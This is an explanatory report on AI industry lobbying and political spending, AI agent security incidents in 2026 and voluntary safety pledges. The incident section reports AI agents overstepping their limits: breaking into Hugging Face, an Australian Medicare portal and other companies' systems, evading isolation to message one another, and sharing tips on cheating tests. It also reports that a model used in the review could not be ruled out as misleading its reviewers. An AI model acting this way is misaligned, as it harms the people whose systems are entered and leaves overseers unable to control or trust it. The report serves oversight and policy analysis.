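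| Meta's committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | About $65 million by February 2026 | State candidates who favour the AI industry |

Brockman donated in his own name, not OpenAI's. Brad Carson, co-founder of the advocacy group ARI, helps lead Public First Action. Meta focused on state elections because states were passing AI laws while Congress was not.

Estimates of the total differ in what they count. Tech Oversight reported that technology companies had put more than $190 million into super PACs for the midterms. Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*, an opinion article from October, put the AI and cryptocurrency industries' combined spending at more than half a billion dollars. It also called crypto the largest spender, at over $200 million. Those figures are consistent only if crypto spent more than $250 million, so they are of little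 use for estimating how much came from AI.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier developers. He entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat in October 2025, and Leading the Future announced its campaign against him the next month.

By February 2026 Leading the Future had spent more than $1 million on the race. Its advertisements attacked Bores for his former job at Palantir, a data company that had worked for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Bores says he left Palantir because of that work. One of the group's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir, which suggests that the group chose the subject because it would hurt Bores among Democrats. A viewer could have watched one of these advertisements without learning that the dispute was about AI regulation.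 A super PAC allied with Public First Action responded by spending about $450,000 on advertisements supporting Bores.

Such a campaign can influence policy whoever wins the seat. Legislators in other states can see that sponsoring a similar bill may attract a million dollars of hostile advertising. But the attacks also gave Bores national attention and an argument he could use to raise money, so they may have encouraged some politicians and frightened others.

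Leading the Future and Public First Action each supported candidates from both parties, so the Democrats' victory in November does not show which AI group succeeded. The groups' win rates would not show this either, because a group can back candidates who would have won anyway. If a super PAC backs 50 candidates, 45 of whom would have won without its help, and 46 win, it can advertise a success rate of 92 per cent even though it changed the result in only one race.

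### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

A company's private requests are better evidence of what it wants than its spending is. In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a paper on the draft AI Act. Some lawmakers wanted to treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk, which would have imposed strict requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was high-risk only in certain uses. The public learned of the paper the following June, after a journalist obtained it through a freedom-of-information request.

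Altman was a prominent advocate of regulation. In May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Eight days later he said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

A person can consistently want licences for a few future models and object to strict rules for every general-purpose system. But Altman asked for strict rules where no bill existed, while his company sought lighter ones where lawmakers were about to vote. The final Act did not impose the classification OpenAI had opposed, but it gave general-purpose models their own duties, with stricter ones for models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

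Other companies lobbied on the Act too. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described efforts to widen the open-source exemption and to raise the computing threshold so that the stricter duties would cover fewer models. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who had helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

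### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 tested the companies' positions in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that much of the industry fought the bill "with all their might" even though it applied only to the largest companies and a narrow class of models.

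Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic first asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to sue a developer before any disaster. Legislators accepted many of them, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might also be dangerous.

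OpenAI's reason for opposing the bill is less convincing because it did not then ask Congress for equally strong rules. In March 2025, it proposed to the White House that developers work with the federal government voluntarily and receive relief from state laws in return. By June 2026, it was asking for a mandatory federal law. OpenAI has consistently preferred federal law to state law, but it has not always supported strict federal rules.

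### The campaign to override state laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium as too blunt, while several larger technology companies supported the idea of overriding state laws. Despite the industry's lobbying, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium, which governors and legislators of both parties disliked.

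Supporters of pre-emption tried again in November, seeking to add it to the annual defence bill. A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked at about the same time. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, promised his party would block the defence bill if it included pre-emption, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*. Congress passed the bill without it.

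Trump signed the executive order on 11 December. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. New York's governor still signed a softened version of the RAISE Act later that month.

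The dispute returned to Congress in 2026, when the White House asked lawmakers to override state AI laws. Anthropic, which had opposed the moratorium a year earlier, then drafted its own bill to override some of those laws. Congress had not passed an override by early December.

### Whether large companies want rules that hurt smaller rivals

Critics often say that the leading developers ask for regulation because it will protect them from competition. Dickinson argues more generally that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established companies.

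The argument starts with fixed costs, which take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits, tests and reports cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, and one with $100 million spends 20 per cent. The large company may gain overall if the rule keeps out a competitor that would have taken more than $20 million a year of its profit. This part of the argument is sound and applies to safety rules in many industries.

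A rule can hold back smaller competitors only if it applies to them. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, as does Illinois's audit requirement. SB 1047 exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train. Under such thresholds, a company with $100 million in revenue would pay nothing for these audits and reports, and would gain an advantage over the leading companies. One economist told Wei and colleagues that worries about regulatory barriers to entry do not apply to "billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of training already keeps most companies out.

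Thresholds do not remove the problem entirely. A company with $490 million in revenue and a 10 per cent profit margin would earn only $2 million more by growing to $510 million, but crossing the threshold would cost it $20 million. It would need about $200 million in extra revenue to cover that cost. A legislature could soften this by phasing in the duties. Thresholds can also change after a law passes, and OpenAI's federal plan does not say where its threshold would be.

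The rules might instead burden other large companies. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a leading company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends little more while its competitors have to catch up. Anthropic, for instance, already pays for outside reviews of some of its safety reports, so a law requiring such reviews would cost it less than it would cost a rival that had never arranged one. Exempting start-ups would not affect this advantage. The public might still benefit, since a rule that helps the company that proposed it can also make its competitors safer.

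Large companies may have other reasons for proposing a rule that would help them. Ball argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out and have more often used existing regulation to their advantage. Using AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, and most interviewees worried more that companies would get weak rules or none. The fight over SB 1047 also fits that worry better than it fits an effort to keep competitors out, because Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed a bill that would have placed duties on them and spared small companies.

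Some who accuse others of seeking protection have interests of their own. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups and has campaigned against rules that would affect them. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of its statements, among others. A large developer lobbying to lower a size threshold or remove an exemption for small companies would be better evidence of protectionism. Neither Anthropic nor Google does this in its main public proposals. Anthropic exempts small companies, and Google starts with a high computing threshold.

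### What spending can show about sincerity

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, since Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. But Steinhauser is right that the money is lopsided, because Leading the Future's early funding was about six times Anthropic's gift.

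A company that wanted a strict law would have to lobby for it, especially if its rivals were lobbying against it, so spending alone does not show that a company is insincere. Anthropic's gift makes it hard to argue that its support for regulation is just talk, because the company paid to help candidates who might regulate it. But the gift does not prove that Anthropic is acting only for the public, since tougher rules could hold back its competitors and a reputation for caution may attract customers and staff.

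When OpenAI proposed in June 2026 to base federal law partly on the RAISE Act, its president, Greg Brockman, had already helped fund Leading the Future's campaign against the politician who sponsored that act. Brockman was spending his own money, and his views may differ from OpenAI's. Leading the Future also chose its target before New York softened the act. But legislators deciding how to vote on an AI bill may pay more attention to the campaign's advertising than to OpenAI's policy paper.

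Outsiders could judge these cases better if companies had to publish any draft bill or amendment they give to lawmakers. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb the industry's influence. But publication would at least let outsiders quickly compare what a company says with what it asks for. The public saw OpenAI's paper on the AI Act nine months after officials did, and saw Anthropic's draft bill only because someone leaked it.

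## What AI companies disclosed about their agents' break-ins in 2026

AI agents are models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as web browsers and computer code. During 2026, agents from several frontier developers entered other organizations' computer systems without permission, mostly during the developers' own tests. No US law required the companies to disclose these break-ins, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). How the companies handled disclosure shows how self-reporting works when a company has bad news.

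All the dates in the table are from 2026. A blank cell means that the reports on the case do not give the information.

| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after early signs from late May | 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
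| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, Australian time | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese |
| Anthropic and three outside organizations | From April | | | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta | | | | By 6 August | Meta |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | | | | |

### Who spoke first

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents' activity. On 20 July they connected it to the break-in and OpenAI told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems,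 companies say*, so investigators might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. The quick admission was to OpenAI's credit, but it doesn't show what the company would have done if Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion.

It is also hard to say when OpenAI first knew about its agents' behaviour. On 10 August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that staff had not noticed it for weeks. In its technical report later that month, OpenAI disclosed that in late May one internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal system, but cybersecurity tests resumed two days later. The leaders handling the response to the 5 July discovery did not understand how much the agents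 had been communicating.

OpenAI could have reported these near misses before the Hugging Face break-in. If a reporting law covered only completed break-ins, a company would not have to report anything until an outsider had already suffered one.

The Medicare case took much longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then took at least another 29 days to send an email about it to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Prime Minister Albanese objected to both the delay and the mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian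 prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts" and had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

The Australian government also caused delays. Services Australia noticed OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the case for nine days. One agency official planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that Albanese wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the breach in June. OpenAI's slowness explains the 83 days before its email, but the company was not solely to blame for the two weeks of public silence that followed.

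OpenAI confirmed another case, which is not in the table, only after Reuters had reported it. The company's agents had spent about two months using a largely dormant German-language wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests. Nolan writes that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It argued that the episode resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour.

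After the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. OpenAI did, however, send the European Commission a report about the wiki. According to Nolan, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to officials within 15 days, and the most severe within two. This requirement may explain why OpenAI informed the Commission but not the representatives. But the Commission would not say when it received the report, and OpenAI may have sent it only after Reuters began asking questions.

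Anthropic announced its agents' break-ins when nobody else seems to have noticed them. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, report that the company searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had entered three companies' systems months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the tests back to April and the disclosure to 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. Anthropic's announcement is the best evidence that voluntary disclosure can work, although the company had overlooked the break-ins for months.

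Anthropic later reported a fourth case, according to Mascellino. In October, MeriTalk (2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that the company's agents had submitted 20 incomplete US visa applications during tests between May and August.

Much less is known about the other two companies, Meta and Google. Meta disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported their cases months after they happened. The evidence about Google is a brief passage in a Ukrainian news article, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. It says that Gemini entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May, and calls this the first known case of its kind. It is doubtful that this was the first if Anthropic's break-ins began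 in April.

Outsiders were the first to disclose all three OpenAI cases, while Anthropic and Meta announced their own. This does not show that OpenAI hides more than its rivals, because the public learns of an incident only if the company reports it or someone else discovers it. A company that hid every break-in would appear to have had none.

### OpenAI's rules for reporting on itself

OpenAI responded to the criticism on 16 September by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with reports on six further incidents. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. One of the six incidents happened in October 2025, eleven months before the public heard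 of it.

Any OpenAI employee can now flag an incident, even if it caused no harm, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. It sets no deadline for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify an outside party, though these matter most to people outside the company.

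The six reports did not include the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI had known about for at least five weeks. OpenAI had a good reason to wait, because Services Australia had taken the portal offline only a day earlier and was still investigating. But a company that decides for itself when a delay is justified can also give this reason when it is weak. An outside official could set a publication date and extend it if repairs took longer than expected.

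### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI also invited outsiders to examine the Hugging Face case. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, agreed on terms with the company on 29 July and spent six days in its offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), also posted on Redwood's website, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

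OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and written reasoning. When the reviewers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and shared a much broader set. They eventually examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

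OpenAI limited the review to 26 June through 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The reviewers could not run the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. The reviewers also could not search the company's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data.

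OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of these terms. The reviewers say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. For example, OpenAI removed information about how it trained and used the main model, which would help outsiders understand why the agents behaved as they did.

The reviewers also had far more material than they could read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The reviewers caught several errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

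Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms made an independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that trade secrets don't justify such limits, since nuclear and aviation companies also have trade secrets and still let outsiders in.

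The report is still useful because it identifies where its evidence is weak and OpenAI allowed it to include embarrassing findings. It gives a credible account of what the agents did during one week in July, but does not assess whether OpenAI should have stopped them in May or June.

### Whether to punish a company that comes forward

Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield use the summer's break-ins to argue against relying on voluntary disclosure. If OpenAI or Anthropic had kept quiet, they write, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents, confirmed what happened or required the companies to disclose them. They want Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, under which licensed verifiers would examine developers. Both have a stake in this proposal, because Hadfield helped develop the idea of licensed private regulators and Freedman runs Fathom, which sponsored California's version.

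Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI did, and the Medicare and wiki cases later reached the public through other people, so Freedman and Hadfield overstate their case when they say the public knows about the hacking only because the companies chose to reveal it. But those discoveries required a victim with a capable security team, a government willing to speak, or employees who would talk to a reporter, and the public can't count on having one of these every time.

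Verifiers might have missed the incidents too. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching billions of runs, and METR needed $400,000 of computing to study just over one week. A verifier that examined a developer twice a year could more realistically check whether the company ran such searches and reported what it found.

The opposing argument is that companies that disclose early are acting in good faith, and that punishing them would teach others to keep quiet. Altman has committed OpenAI to a "great culture of transparent reporting", according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. METR's report acknowledges that concern about discouraging disclosure affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. This is a drawback of relying on companies to invite reviewers, since even a conscientious reviewer has to consider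 how its report might affect future invitations.

Whether punishment discourages disclosure depends on what the law punishes. Suppose announcing a break-in costs a company $20 million in lost business. If it stays silent, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will expose the break-in, which would cost it $100 million, so silence costs $10 million on average.

- **A $30 million fine for the break-in itself** raises the cost of disclosure to $50 million, but the average cost of silence only to $13 million. The company has more reason to hide the incident than before.
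- **A $150 million fine for concealment alone** leaves the cost of disclosure at $20 million and raises the average cost of silence to $25 million. Disclosure becomes the cheaper choice.

American aviation uses a similar distinction. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. If they report within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, except for accidents and crimes. A law for AI could likewise be lenient towards developers that promptly reported break-ins and strict towards those that hid them, but someone would still need a reasonable chance of discovering the hidden ones.

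### Evaluators inside the companies

In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown to allow more time to understand and address the risks of AI. The news agency ANI described three steps in his plan: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Musk also supported Amodei's proposal. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and David Sacks were among those who resisted a slowdown, according to The Indian Express.

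An embedded evaluator works inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. METR's reviewers arrived at OpenAI after the damage and examined the period OpenAI had chosen. An evaluator already there in late May might have heard about the agents' messages, asked whether the security team knew, and followed the problem into July. Embedded evaluators would help most with failures like OpenAI's, in which different teams each saw part of the danger.

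A company could still limit which meetings an evaluator attends, edit the findings or end the arrangement after an unwelcome report, so working in the company's building does not make an evaluator independent. As with auditors, independence also depends on who chooses and pays the evaluator. A promise to host evaluators would be much stronger if they could report a serious danger to the government without the company's permission.

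When METR studied Anthropic's research from inside the company, Anthropic redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions. Less is publicly known about what OpenAI has done to keep its promise. The federal government has begun to consider making incident reports mandatory.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

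The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and it can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. It could act against a developer that misled customers about its safety tests, but it has no general power to decide which models are safe enough to release. The agency usually keeps its investigations confidential until it sues or settles, so the public knows little about this one beyond its existence.

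## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

On 21 July 2023, President Biden's White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and the data company Palantir, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. President Trump obtained a second pledge, the Accord, on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have signed both, so their record on the first is some guide to how they may act on the second.

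### Eight promises to President Biden

In a three-page document, the companies promised to:

- have their own staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangers, a practice called red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and with one another;
- protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it;
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
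- develop watermarks or other ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, and on their safety tests;
- study harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are easy to judge, such as offering a reward for finding weaknesses in a company's models. Others are vague. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) singles out the seventh promise, in which companies "commit generally" to aims such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children". A company could claim to have kept it by hiring one privacy engineer or by redesigning all its products. The red-teaming promise similarly does not specify how much testing is enough.

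The July text also covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. It therefore did not require a company to test a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

The companies said they would keep their voluntary commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the commitments.

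### How sixteen companies scored

The White House assigned no one to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang and her colleagues tried to check from outside by turning the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, each based on the commitments' own wording. For the promise about rewards, for example, they tested separately whether the company had set up rewards, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses in its AI, and whether its existing reward programme for software bugs included AI systems.

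With 16 companies, this made 480 scores. The researchers used only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

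The companies scored an average of 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta scored 67 and Nvidia 50. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where most scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, because it scores Palantir at zero in the text and at 100 per cent in a table, but either figure is the lowest average for the eight pledges. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave federal testers access to their models. None of the 16 companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

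Watermarking had the highest average, 92 per cent, but that figure is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received those points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 per cent.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September. The White House had started with leading developers, which already had safety teams and published long reports on their models, so the gap does not show that signing early made companies more careful. The study also has no scores from before the pledge or for companies that never signed it, such as Musk's xAI, so it can't measure how much the pledge changed companies' conduct.

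### What a zero means

A company received a zero when the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it had kept a promise, which does not prove that it broke the promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to discuss the rest. For example, it might not want to reveal how it secures its model weights because the details could help thieves.

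A company's silence about its security is weak evidence of neglect. But a reward for finding weaknesses works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that offers one has every reason to announce it. Eight of the 16 companies still scored zero on the promise to offer such rewards, and the average was 34 per cent. This is stronger evidence of neglect than the lower score for securing model weights.

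The scoring could also be too generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation. The researchers chose to credit any constructive step and not to subtract points for contradictory behaviour.

Companies sometimes gave themselves more credit than the researchers did. Meta claimed that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing reports about its models, although anyone could read those reports. Salesforce cited a reward programme for reporting security flaws but did not say that it covered its AI systems.

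Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what would count as keeping them and require companies to report publicly on what they have done, perhaps after six months. The White House had this advice a year before the Accord.

### The four layers of the Accord

The Accord fits on one page. Its title uses "Super Intelligence" only as a new name for AI, though the term usually means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new name in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In the order, he also asked for a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard.

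The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
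2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees this work, receives the teams' and auditors' reports, and makes sure that someone fixes the problems they identify.

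The clause on hacking clearly responds to the summer's break-ins. It is also the most demanding part of the document, because a single new break-in would show that a company's controls had failed.

The auditor has to check only whether a safeguard works as intended, not whether it is sufficient. Suppose a company builds a filter meant to block 90 per cent of requests for help with a chemical weapon, and an auditor confirms that it does. The auditor has not judged whether letting one request in ten through is safe. Google's proposed procedural audits have the same weakness. An auditor under the Accord could choose to assess whether the safeguard is sufficient, but the company has not promised to let it.

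Listed companies have long used a similar structure for their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. The energy company Enron had all four when it collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also taken over much of its internal auditing, and in 2000 earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it.

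Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a body to inspect the auditors. It also required every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent. Executives had to certify the accounts and could go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The Accord copies the four layers of corporate auditing without these rules.

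Each company can interpret the word "independent" for itself. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace any director on its committee. An auditor could call itself independent and still earn most of its income from the company it audits.

### What the Accord leaves out

The Accord contains no penalties or deadlines. It does not name auditors or specify who should choose and pay them. The board committee must ensure that problems are fixed, but the Accord does not explicitly empower the committee or the auditor to delay a release until then. The pledge applies to companies that train and deploy "frontier models" but sets no threshold for what counts as one.

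The Accord also does not require any company to publish its auditor's findings or send them to the government. The 2023 commitments went further on this point, since they included public reports on safety tests. The Accord has no equivalent to the 2023 promises on model theft, watermarks, bias and children.

| | 2023 commitments | The Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | Six companies |
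| Who works out the details | Each company | Each company; the six also meet to agree on standards |
| Who checks | Internal and outside testers examine the models, but nobody checks whether companies keep the other promises | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Who pays the checker | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Who sees the findings | The public, through reports on models | The company's board committee |
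| Who can stop a release | The company | The company |
| Penalties | None | None |

OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal illustrates the gap. If the Accord had been in force in June, OpenAI's internal team would have had to make sure someone fixed the problem, and the board committee would have received a report. But the Accord would not have required OpenAI to tell the Australian government, which waited 83 days to hear from the company.

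The pledge may still have some legal force. The FTC has treated broken public promises as consumer deception. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the company settled. A signatory that told customers it had an independent auditor when it had none would be taking a real legal risk. A promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to enforce, because the company could argue that almost any controls were robust.

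### Who signed and who only attended

Chief executives Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai signed the Accord with Trump, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. xAI also joined, a leading developer that had signed the Seoul commitments on safety frameworks in 2024 but not the White House pledge of 2023.

The executives who attended the meeting but did not sign included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The White House may have wanted a short list, so the missing signatures do not necessarily indicate a protest. But Microsoft and Amazon both train their own models and signed in 2023, so the 2026 pledge leaves out two large developers that the first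 one covered.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

Zuckerberg defended the Accord most fully, calling it "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended. A company with four layers of checks is indeed more likely to catch its own mistakes than a company with one, but the public has little reason to feel more confident until it learns something from those checks. Zuckerberg had also reportedly argued in private against a national AI regulator, so he may prefer the Accord as an alternative to regulation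 rather than as a first step towards it.

Critics objected that a moral obligation is a poor way to regulate frontier AI. An example emerged on the day of the signing. Basu relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, people at OpenAI noticed the danger but could not make the executives listen. The Accord's second and fourth layers address this problem by asking companies to "empower" the internal team and have it report to the board. Their success will depend on whether a company lets that team block a product launch.

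The signatories concede that lawmakers or regulators may one day have good reason to make the four layers compulsory. Basu reads this as leaving room for stricter federal regulation. The text does not commit anyone to supporting a particular bill, and some senators were already trying to pass one.

### What happened in the Senate

On the day Trump and the executives signed the Accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*), which would have made reviews of advanced AI mandatory. Warner, a Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, requested unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office.

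The Senate never voted on the bill, so one objection does not show that most senators opposed it. Warner promised to keep pushing, but he expected Congress to stay away until after the elections on 3 November.

The same shortcut had failed two weeks earlier for a Republican bill. Senator John Kennedy wanted every advanced model sold in the United States to have a "kill switch" controlled by the developer, not the government. Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that a broad mandate might reach search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul offered a bipartisan study committee instead, but Kennedy refused, saying another study would only cause more delay.

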